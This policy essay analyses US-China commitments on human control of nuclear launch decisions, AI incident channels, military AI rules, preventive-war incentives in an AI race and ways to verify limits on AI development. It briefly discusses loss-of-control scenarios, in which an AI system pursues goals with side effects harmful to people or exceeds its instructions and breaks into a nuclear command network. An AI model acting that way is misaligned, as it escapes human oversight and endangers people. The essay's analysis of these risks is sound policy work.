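The 2024 commitment is a single sentence in which the leaders affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Biden's national security adviser told reporters that the two countries had never said this before (White House, *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, 2024). The Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported that China's official summary of the meeting made the same point.

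Xi visited Washington in September 2026, and China and the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other and a dialogue on AI, with the next round due in November (Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026)). They also planned to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026).

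The American and Chinese accounts of the September agreement used different terms. The American account, quoted in Lonergan's *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026), described a dialogue on "Super Intelligence" and a channel for "SI incidents". China's Foreign Ministry said it respected the American term, according to Xinhua's *外交部发言人就人工智能问题答记者问* (2026), but Chinese statements kept to "AI". The difference could matter in practice because a malfunction in a simple drone program is plainly an AI incident, but an American official might not think it belonged on a channel for superintelligence.

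It isn't clear whether the November round took place. Bessent said on November 10 that the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). A week later the talks were still pending, and neither government had said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026)). Trump and Xi met on November 19 and discussed AI, but neither China's account nor Bessent's reported remarks afterwards mentioned a separate session for officials.

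On November 20 Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed to keep people involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). China's account, in Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), doesn't confirm this. It reports Xi saying that the two countries should ensure that AI "always remains under human control", but doesn't mention military operations. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the understanding would work.

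| Date | Subject | American account | Chinese account |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| November 2024 | Nuclear weapons | People control the decision to use them | The same |
| September 2026 | Talks and alerts | A dialogue and an incident channel on "super intelligence" | A dialogue and an incident channel on AI |
| November 2026 | Military operations | No major operation without a person involved | AI stays under human control, with no mention of operations |

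China may well agree with Bessent's version. In June its disarmament ambassador told a UN meeting that weapons should remain under human control. Still, one official's description of a private conversation is weaker evidence of a shared rule than the two matching statements of 2024.

Trump, Xi and President Putin of Russia also issued a joint declaration in Shenzhen. Its four points, published in full in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), cover UN reform, fuel supplies, the International Criminal Court and nuclear war. The leaders promise a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but don't mention AI. The declaration would have been a natural place to bring in Russia, which had no part in the 2024 statement.

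The three leaders did repeat that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", a formula that Reagan and Gorbachev first endorsed in 1985. They had more trouble with limits on the number of weapons. According to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026), Trump said that morning that China would stop its nuclear buildup if the United States gave up 2,000 weapons, and that this would be hard to do. Leaders can repeat the formula easily partly because it doesn't require them to give anything up.

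### How much does "major" cover?

In the same interview, Bessent put the rule on military operations in three ways, which would allow different things.

| Bessent's version, paraphrased | A defense system shoots down a missile by itself | A general approves an offensive, then AI picks every target |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People take part in any military decision that AI makes | Forbidden | Forbidden |
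| AI does not act autonomously in major military actions | Probably allowed | Unclear |
| No major operation starts without a person involved | Probably allowed | Allowed |

"Major" is a matter of degree, and so is "involved". An attack by ten drones is probably minor and one by ten thousand is probably major, but there is no obvious place to draw the line between them. A cyberattack that cuts off a city's power for an hour could count either way. The term "nuclear weapon" is clearer because it applies regardless of the weapon's size. So the newer rule limits an act but has much of the vagueness of a limit on capability.

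Keeping it would also mean giving up more. In September China's state security minister, Chen Yixin, wrote that AI had moved from a supporting role on the battlefield to a key one, and cited AI-directed strikes in the American and Israeli war with Iran. An army that lets AI choose targets faster than people can review them may gain a real advantage. If both countries gave that up, it would be better evidence of restraint than anything they have done about nuclear launches, but each would have trouble telling whether the other had.

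### From a warning to a launch

A leader's order to use nuclear weapons comes at the end of a long process. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (Shanahan, 2025) lists the five functions that American doctrine gives to nuclear command and control: managing the forces, planning how to use them, monitoring the situation, making decisions, and directing the forces to act or stop. A vast network of communications and equipment supports these functions. The US Air Force alone owns more than 100 of the systems in it, and many ordinary sensors and intelligence tools outside the network feed information into it.

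AI could do some of the work at every stage, as in these examples.

| Stage | What AI could do | Would the 2024 sentence forbid it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Warning | Pick out a missile launch in satellite data | No |
| Analysis | Combine reports into a judgment that an attack has begun | No |
| Advice | Rank the possible responses and estimate the deaths from each | No |
| Decision | Choose whether to use nuclear weapons | Yes |
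| Carrying out the order | Assign missiles to targets after a person has decided | Unclear |

Shanahan, a retired general, says the international consensus covers the "authorization or execution" of a launch, but the 2024 sentence covers only the decision. If a president ordered a limited strike and AI then chose the targets, the two governments could disagree about whether a person had controlled the decision.

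The 2024 statement leaves a bigger gap in the steps before the decision. Suppose a president has eight minutes to respond to a warning. One AI system has identified 40 incoming missiles, another has concluded from intercepted messages that the attack is deliberate, and a third has drafted three possible responses. If the president picks one, a person has made the decision, as the statement requires, but everything the president knew about the attack came from AI.

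The usual protection against a false alarm is to wait for a second source. Suppose that at a tense moment each of two warning systems has a 1 in 1,000 chance of reporting an attack that isn't happening. If their errors are independent, the chance that both are wrong is 1 in a million. But suppose both use the same AI model to interpret their data, and half of each system's false alarms come from model errors that affect both at once. The chance that both are wrong is then about 1 in 2,000, which is 500 times as high. The president would still see two reports of an attack and might not know that both relied on the same model.

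Shanahan worries about this kind of hidden influence. Decision-makers may not know that AI shaped an intelligence report, especially if it came from a system outside the nuclear network. People also tend to trust machines too much, particularly under stress and time pressure. An adversary could exploit this by faking a video of a general or feeding false data into a warning system. In 2025, Shanahan thought language models were too unreliable for such work. They have improved a great deal since, which may reduce some errors but also gives officials more reason to rely on them.

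None of this requires anyone to break the 2024 commitment. In March 2025 the head of US nuclear forces, General Anthony Cotton, told senators that his command would use AI to speed up decision-making, while keeping AI subordinate to human authority. This use of AI is consistent with the commitment, but it could leave a president with full authority and very little independent information.

Governments have sometimes used broader wording. In a 2022 UN working paper, the United States, Britain and France promised human control over all actions "critical to informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons. "Informing" would cover much warning and advisory work, though officials would have to decide which actions were critical. The paper didn't mention AI. According to Shanahan, a draft American declaration on military AI included similar wording, but the published version didn't mention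 nuclear weapons.

In late 2025 the UN General Assembly passed a resolution on the risks of putting AI into nuclear command, control and communications, and the United States and Russia voted against it. A year earlier, the United States had affirmed that humans, not AI, should control missile launches, so a vote against the resolution doesn't mean that a government plans to let AI launch them. It does suggest that governments that support human control in principle won't always support a text about the wider system.

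### Why this line came first

Two governments can easily promise that people will decide whether to use nuclear weapons. The promise leaves out the difficult questions about warning and advice, and it requires little change to their plans. Shanahan saw no evidence in 2025 that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its formal procedures for nuclear decisions.

Each government also has its own reasons to keep people in charge. A mistaken launch would be a catastrophe for the country that made it, whatever its rival's rules were, and leaders rarely want to give up control of their most destructive weapons. Lonergan points out that China sees AI partly as a risk to the ruling party's security, and the party has obvious reasons not to let a machine start a war.

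Handing launch authority to an AI is a distinct act, like copying model weights, but outsiders would find it hard to see because nothing visible has to change. A satellite can't show whether the officer at a console is making a decision or approving whatever the computer recommends. The difficulty of checking would be a serious weakness if each side kept people in charge only because it expected the other to do the same. At present it may not matter much, because each side would probably keep people in charge anyway.

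That could change if a government came to fear that people would be too slow. Suppose an enemy has a yearly chance *d* of destroying a country's leaders and nuclear forces before anyone can order a reply. Suppose also that an automatic system would deter this attack completely, but has a yearly chance *f* of launching by mistake. If the two disasters are equally bad, automation makes the country safer only when *d* exceeds *f*. With *d* at 1 in 10,000 and *f* at 1 in 1,000, the country should keep people in charge. If an enemy's new technology raised *d* to 1 in 500, automation would start to look attractive.

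Shanahan gives a plausible way this could happen. AI might let a country track its rival's missile submarines and mobile launchers, the forces most likely to survive a first strike. The rival would then be less confident that it could retaliate. The Soviet Union had a similar fear late in the Cold War and built a system, often called Dead Hand, to make retaliation possible even if its leaders were dead. Its designers reportedly considered making it fully automatic but left the final step to a few officers.

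### Does a rule count if nobody meant to break it?

Neither side is known to have violated the 2024 nuclear statement in the two years since it was made. By the standard used for earlier rivalries, this is weak evidence that the statement restrains them, because neither is known to have wanted to cross the line. In February 2026 Lora Saalman of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute wrote that both countries showed signs of integrating AI more deeply into nuclear and related systems. That suggests growing pressure on the commitment, but it is far from a plan to give AI launch authority.

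It is even weaker evidence about tacit limits, because the two governments stated the rule openly and didn't have to infer it from each other's behavior. And if each would keep people in charge whatever the other did, neither has had to rely on the other doing the same.

The statement could still be useful later. If a new technology made automatic retaliation tempting, the two governments would already have named a line in public, and neither could deny it without contradicting its own president. The statement may also calm fears. Shanahan notes that even a mistaken belief that a rival is automating its nuclear forces could be destabilizing. But one sentence from an earlier summit might not stop a government frightened enough to automate.

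Countries give up little by accepting this rule, which makes the comparison with capability limits less fair, but they give up little partly because the rule limits an act. The corresponding capability limit would ban any AI system able to manage a nuclear war. Many general skills could contribute to that ability, including analyzing images, planning and writing software, so the limit could stop a country from building systems it wants for hospitals and factories. The act-based limit lets both countries keep all of those systems and rules out one use of them. Limits on acts may therefore be easier to accept because they restrict less of the technology, even where they have no advantage as focal points.

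### Red lines from American and Chinese experts

In September 2026, two members of a long-running dialogue between the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University proposed more detailed rules. According to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026), Melanie Sisson of Brookings argued that only people should be able to start AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University proposed red lines against AI deciding by itself to use nuclear weapons or attack nuclear command systems, along with protections for infrastructure such as energy, finance and healthcare. Neither government has publicly endorsed the proposals.

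A rule on who may start a cyberattack would address the danger that an AI system might exceed its instructions and break into a nuclear network. The victim could then have only minutes to decide whether the other government had ordered the intrusion. But the intrusion would look much the same to the victim whether or not a person had approved it, so the rule, like the 2015 understanding on commercial hacking, depends on something only the attacker knows. A ban on all hacking of nuclear command systems would be simpler, because any intrusion would break it. Both countries may be unwilling to promise that, since each could have military reasons to get inside those systems during a war.

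Jiang also wants the two countries to agree on what "meaningful human control" means, so that they can't use the same words to justify different amounts of autonomy. A similar problem arose after Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026. Both governments said they wanted "strategic stability", but according to Liu's *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, their accounts showed that they meant different things by it. The vague wording made that agreement easier to reach. A vague phrase about human control might also make agreement easier, but each army would then interpret it for itself.

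A definition would need to require more than a person pressing the button. It might require that people could see the original sensor data, that at least one warning came from a system without AI, or that the person had enough time and authority to refuse. These conditions would preserve a leader's independent judgment better than the 2024 sentence does. They would also be much harder to agree on without negotiating, and a rival could hardly verify them without access to some of a country's most secret systems.

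### Confidence-building instead of arms control

Lonergan thinks it is more useful to judge the September dialogue and incident channel as confidence-building measures than as arms control. Such measures are voluntary, non-binding steps that make rivals more transparent to each other and help them communicate, so an accident or misunderstanding is less likely to lead to conflict. They wouldn't slow AI development in either country or change which one was ahead. It would therefore be unfair to call them failures because they lack inspectors.

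This seems right, but it also limits what the measures can show, because a government that agrees to report accidents hasn't agreed to stop doing anything. Better communication could still help preserve an existing limit. If an American AI system entered a Chinese military network by accident, Beijing might take Washington's silence as evidence that the intrusion was deliberate. A prompt warning would at least disclose the incident, and both sides could discuss it without treating it as a decision to cross a line.

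The warning would have to arrive in time and be believable. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University doubts the value of the existing military hotline, because Chinese officials refused to answer American calls about a suspected spy balloon in February 2023. She thinks nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk until top leaders decide how to respond, which could take days. AI systems attacking and defending networks could escalate a conflict in minutes. Jiang's proposal for a dedicated military hotline for AI incidents might help if officers on both sides were allowed to answer it, but the hotline wouldn't by itself change who in Beijing is allowed to speak.

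An attacker could also call a deliberate operation an accident. A warning would be more convincing if the sender shut down the system involved, or gave details that helped the other side remove it from its networks. The two governments could practice on minor incidents. An AI incident channel could become as routine as the superpowers' quiet inquiries about large nuclear tests, but officials would have to start using it before a crisis.

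## Can limits on acts do the job that capability thresholds are meant to do?

Even if the United States and China never bomb each other's data centers, never steal each other's model weights, and keep people in charge of their nuclear weapons, one of them could still build AI good enough to dominate the other, or a system that nobody can control. These limits may be easy to keep partly because they don't restrict building either one. A rule against sabotage could even bring these dangers sooner, since a developer that doesn't fear attacks can work faster.

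### A promise that nobody could enforce

Delaney's *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* uses an idea from James Fearon to explain why a trailing state might attack. War destroys things that the two sides could have shared, so some bargain usually suits both better than fighting. If Strongland has an 80 percent chance of beating Weakville, Weakville could hand over 80 percent of what they would fight over, and both would avoid the losses of war.

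The bargain can fail if the balance of power is about to shift. Suppose the two are evenly matched today, but Strongland would almost certainly win a war fought two years from now. Strongland can promise to go on taking only half, but in two years it will have no need to keep that promise. Weakville knows this, so it may prefer to fight now, while it still has an even chance. Political scientists call this a commitment problem.

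Advanced AI could make the problem unusually severe. A state that breaks a treaty normally risks losing trade and allies. But if advanced AI gave it a decisive strategic advantage, meaning it could get its way in every field and keep that position, it could ignore those penalties.

As a rough calculation, suppose a trailing state values its present position at 100 and being dominated at 0. Attacking the rival's AI project now would leave it with 40 on average, allowing for the war that might follow. It should attack only if it thinks the chance of being dominated if it waits is above 60 percent.

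According to *Demonstrating Restraint*, that chance depends on three things a rival of the United States might doubt: whether AI can provide a decisive advantage, whether the United States is on track to get one, and whether it would use one to threaten other countries' survival. If the rival gives each of these a 90 percent chance, assuming the ones before it hold, the combined chance is about 73 percent and the rival attacks. If it gives each 70 percent, the combined chance is about 34 percent and it waits. If nuclear war were so likely that attacking would leave the rival with only 10, it would attack only if the combined chance were above 90 percent.

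Even with a clear line, so that both sides knew what counted as an attack, a desperate state might attack anyway. The threat of retaliation in kind would also deter it less than usual. Karl Mueller, writing in the Perry World House and RAND collection, points out that a state losing the race might be quite willing to trade its rook for the opponent's queen. If each side destroyed the other's best data center, the leader would lose more.

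Katzke and Futerman argue that a state can race to superintelligence without a serious risk of war only if its rivals don't realize what superintelligence could do, can't tell how close it is, or think they may win. If rivals didn't realize what it could do, there would be little reason to race them. Katzke and Futerman doubt that such a large project could stay secret, and rivals would think they may win only if the race were so close that nobody could spare time for safety. But a trailing state has options other than war. Mueller suggests that China might be content to let the Americans reach superintelligence first, then copy what they had done and try to put it to better use.

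### Would the leader really dominate?

The case for a decisive advantage starts with speed. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, who thinks that in a rapid intelligence explosion, a lead of a few months could separate roughly human-level systems from much better ones. The leader could then use its AI to disable a rival's nuclear forces by hacking. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that the leader could use AI to find those forces before an attack.

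In the OpenAI paper *AI and International Security*, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) consider what would happen if AI made research on undersea sensing ten times as fast from 2030. By 2040, the field would have made a century's worth of progress at the old pace, before the last of twelve planned American missile submarines had made its first deployment. Those submarines deter an attack only as long as they are hard to find.

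Fearon makes the main argument on the other side, also in the Perry World House and RAND collection. To disarm a nuclear power, an attacker has to destroy almost everything at once, and it can't rehearse. If a country has 200 weapons sites and launchers, and the attacker has a 99 percent chance of destroying each one independently, it has only about a 13 percent chance of destroying them all. At 99.9 percent each, there is still nearly a one in five chance that something survives. An attacker would also have trouble knowing whether its true chance per target was 99 percent or 99.9.

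The defender can make its nuclear forces harder to disable by using decoys, disconnecting its launch systems from outside networks, or moving submarines into large lakes where enemy ships can't hunt them. Greater wealth wouldn't guarantee an attacker success either. North Korea's economy is tiny beside America's, but its nuclear weapons make it fairly safe from invasion.

The two camps sometimes cite the same technology. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* lists "fog-of-war machines", which would make battlefield information untrustworthy, as one possible source of the leader's advantage. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, cites Edward Geist's argument that such machines could instead help nuclear deterrence survive. Geist's argument seems better in this case, because a country hiding its missiles needs only to confuse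 an attacker who must know where they all are.

A better reason to worry is that defenders may not have time to adapt. A navy can't replace its submarines in a year, and an AI-driven discovery might make them easy to find in much less time than that. But the attacker would also need time to build the sensors and weapons and train people to use them. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* similarly concludes that decisive victories between great powers would remain very difficult, because militaries respond to each other.

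Informed people still disagree widely. Delaney thinks a country that developed superintelligence alone would have a more than 50 percent chance of gaining a decisive advantage. A reader who had spent part of the year studying the question replied that the chance was below 10 percent. Pruet and colleagues interviewed senior national security figures and found nobody who was confident they could predict the outcome.

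Fearon's argument suggests that a complete and lasting military advantage over a well-prepared nuclear power is unlikely, but it doesn't rule one out. It may also not reassure leaders. As Mueller points out, they act on what they believe, so a government could start a war to prevent a disarming strike that was never possible.

### Losing control without breaking a rule

A rule against attacking rivals wouldn't help if a state lost control of its AI, because the system could do harm without being hostile. Rendall and colleagues are most concerned that it might pursue goals whose side effects harm people, for example by using up resources that people need.

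Katzke and Futerman argue that the danger of losing control of AI rises with the danger that one state gains a decisive advantage. A state can gain that advantage only if AI improves too fast for its rivals to catch up, and the same speed gives its researchers less time to learn how to control what they have built.

They also show why a government might go ahead despite the danger it sees. In their example, the United States thinks it has a 10 percent chance of losing control of a superintelligence it is about to build. It also thinks that if it holds back, there is a 20 percent chance that China will build one, which it considers as bad as losing control. So it builds its own. If inspections could cut the chance of China building one to 5 percent, the United States would do better to wait. A rule against sabotage or theft would not directly change either probability.

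*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) describes a similar situation, in which both states would rather pause together than race together, but each fears the other would use the pause to get ahead. To escape this situation, they need to know something about each other's development.

### What limits on acts can still do

Supporters of limits on acts can fairly answer that the limits were never meant to decide who gets ahead. European armies refrained from using gas on the battlefield in the Second World War and still fought until one side was completely defeated. A limit on sabotage is worth having if it keeps competition over AI from turning into a war between nuclear powers.

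Such limits also don't have to wait for a treaty, which could take a long time. Scher and colleagues, who want a ban on large training runs, expect governments to start with confidence-building and transparency and work up to the full agreement. Chatham House thinks a lasting system for governing AI may emerge only in response to a crisis. A crude rule that both sides already understand could help in the meantime.

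Lonergan similarly thinks particular military uses of AI may be easier to deter than the development of a future superintelligence, though a state might still struggle to tell whether a rival had deliberately broken a rule against such uses.

Limits on acts could fail just when an attack would be most dangerous. In the calculation above, the trailing state keeps to the rule while it doubts that its rival will dominate it. Some of those doubts may disappear as the rival gets closer to superintelligence. These limits therefore look more useful for preventing an early war over a distant threat than for getting rivals safely through the final stage of a race.

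Limits on acts also leave most of the competition unrestricted. The United States could go on restricting chip exports to China, and both countries could build data centers as fast as their electricity supply allowed. But effective export controls would widen the gap in AI capability between the two countries, which would give China more reason to fear what the United States might soon be able to do.

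A country can respect every limit on hostile acts and still push a rival toward breaking one. Mueller cites Japan's decision to go to war in 1941 as a case of strategic desperation. The American oil embargo that year was not an armed attack, but it helped convince Japan's leaders that their position would only get worse.

### Lines at visible steps in development

Rivals could also draw lines at steps a developer takes toward a feared capability. These lines would leave some of the danger in place, but they could give a trailing state a warning. If that state trusted the warning to come in time, it would have less reason to attack early.

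A developer that started a training run above a declared size would know it had done so, and its government could find out. A rival would probably see only the building, and satellites are unlikely even to show whether it is an AI data center, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025).

A developer could approach this line gradually, with each run a little larger than the last, or stop just below it, as with any compute threshold. A company could announce its large runs voluntarily, but rivals would have no way to know about the runs it didn't announce, so the line would need a treaty. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals for international agreements. Seven rely on on-site inspectors, and four would require an authority to approve training in advance.

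Outsiders can sometimes see a project being moved to a hidden or hardened site, even if they can't see the result. When Iran was building an underground centrifuge hall at Natanz, satellites couldn't image the inside of the mountain, so analysts tracked the construction workers and estimated that the hall was perhaps 18 to 24 months from completion (Defense One, 2021).

A data center may be easier to hide. Epoch AI has identified the sites of only 15 percent of the world's frontier AI chips, though it looked only for large sites. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) examines whether states could put secret computing under the sea. It is still unclear whether they could do this at the scale needed to train frontier models.

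Digging into a mountain is a distinct act, but a developer can also harden a site gradually, with thicker walls, more guards and then air defenses. After the drone attacks of 2026, a developer would have good reason to do all of this even if it had no plans for dominance. Even without a treaty, rivals might treat a move underground as a warning sign. A tacit rule against secret sites would be much weaker, because a state that hid its project well would appear to be complying.

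If a state shut out inspectors, their governments would know at once, and the state would know that they knew. Few other steps in AI development are so clear. But a state can also shut inspectors out gradually, if its officials delay visas, close off a few rooms or leave a camera broken.

Much would be lost if a state shut out inspectors. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes how they could look for undeclared computers, check that nobody had moved or altered the chips, and compare a building with its plans to rule out hidden rooms. But a line against shutting out inspectors requires an earlier agreement to let them in, though not necessarily a full treaty.

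A clear violation also doesn't guarantee a response. North Korea expelled international nuclear inspectors in December 2002 and tested a bomb in October 2006, and nobody attacked its nuclear sites in between. Other governments had plenty of warning but no military option they were willing to use.

**Handing AI research to AI systems.** Of the four, this matters most for both dominance and loss of control, but it is the worst place to draw a line. Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Seventeen described a gradual path in which AI first speeds up programming, then handles parts of a project under human direction, and finally runs whole research cycles.

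Outsiders might see little of this. Of the 20 researchers who gave a clear view, half expected companies to keep models capable of AI research in-house, and only a fifth expected a public release. The researchers disagreed about whether regulatory red lines were a good idea, but almost all favored some form of transparency.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that more AI participation in research doesn't by itself show that AI is improving itself in a sustained way. A rule would therefore need a narrower boundary. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) covers how governments could check compliance with limits on research, but it takes no position on where the boundary should be. Rivals would need a detailed treaty and access to each other's laboratories.

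### How a leading state could show restraint

The leader could also try to make its rivals less afraid of what it would do with its lead. *Demonstrating Restraint*, by Patell and Guest, looks for ways the United States could show that it wouldn't use powerful AI to threaten other countries' survival.

They identify two difficulties. A penalty that seems large now may seem trivial to a country that AI has made far richer and stronger. A government's intentions can also change, either because new people take office or because its current leaders find they like having so much power.

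A government proves very little by spending money in advance to look peaceful. Suppose domination would be worth 100 to an aggressive government. If it spends 30 on reassuring its rivals, that money is gone whatever it does next, so it still gains 100 by dominating them. If it would forfeit the 30 only by breaking its promise not to dominate them, it still comes out 70 ahead. The penalty for breaking the promise would have to be at least 100 to deter it.

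Some of the measures that Patell and Guest suggest could start soon. Developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that define how their models should behave. Presidents could appoint people with a record of restraint. Congress could require consultation before any first strike and tighten the exceptions that let a president take covert action without telling most of its members. Patell and Guest don't expect any one of these measures to be enough. Some could backfire. For example, new rules for secret weapons designed by AI might suggest that such weapons were close.

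Other ideas are much more speculative. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely, so that the host could seize or destroy them if the United States threatened another state's survival. It could also build weapons that work only after an enemy attacks, or systems that automatically disable important American assets if the United States strikes first. Patell and Guest think it very unlikely that the United States would agree to such measures today.

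The plan for chips abroad has one advantage that they don't discuss. Shipping the chips home would be visible, so rivals would get a warning that they wouldn't get if Washington simply changed its mind. But the United States might have an innocent reason to move the chips, given what happened to data centers in the Gulf in 2026. Rivals would also have to believe that the United States had no comparable stock of chips hidden at home, which would again require inspectors.

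The leader may not need to reassure its rivals completely. In the earlier calculation, a state that put all three chances at 90 percent saw a 73 percent risk of being dominated and attacked. If the leader could persuade that state that the chance of hostile intentions was only 60 percent, the risk would fall to about 49 percent and the state would wait. Patell and Guest think restraint could work best while rivals are still unsure what AI can do and what the United States wants. If so, the best time to show restraint is well before anyone has a decisive lead.

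### Comparing the lines

The ratings below are rough judgments. Visibility is how easily a rival government could tell that someone had crossed the line, and resistance to erosion is how hard the line would be to cross in small steps.

| Line | Visibility | Resistance to erosion | Danger addressed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Hostile or reckless acts** | | | |
| Destroying a data center in peacetime | High | High | War over AI |
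| Secretly sabotaging a training run | Low | Low | Retaliation and escalation |
| Copying model weights | Low | High | Sudden loss of a lead; spread of a dangerous model |
| Giving AI authority to launch nuclear weapons | Low | Medium | Accidental nuclear war |
| **Acts of development** | | | |
| Starting a training run above a declared size | Low without inspectors | Low | Rapid growth in capability |
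| Moving to a hidden or hardened site | Medium for construction, low for a well-hidden site | Medium | Loss of warning |
| Shutting out inspectors | High | Medium | Loss of warning |
| Handing AI research to AI systems | Low | Low | Decisive advantage; loss of control |
| **Capability levels** | | | |
| Ability to do AI research without people | Low | Low | Decisive advantage; loss of control |
| Ability to break into well-defended networks | Low until the developer announces it | Low | Severe cyberattacks; threats to nuclear forces |
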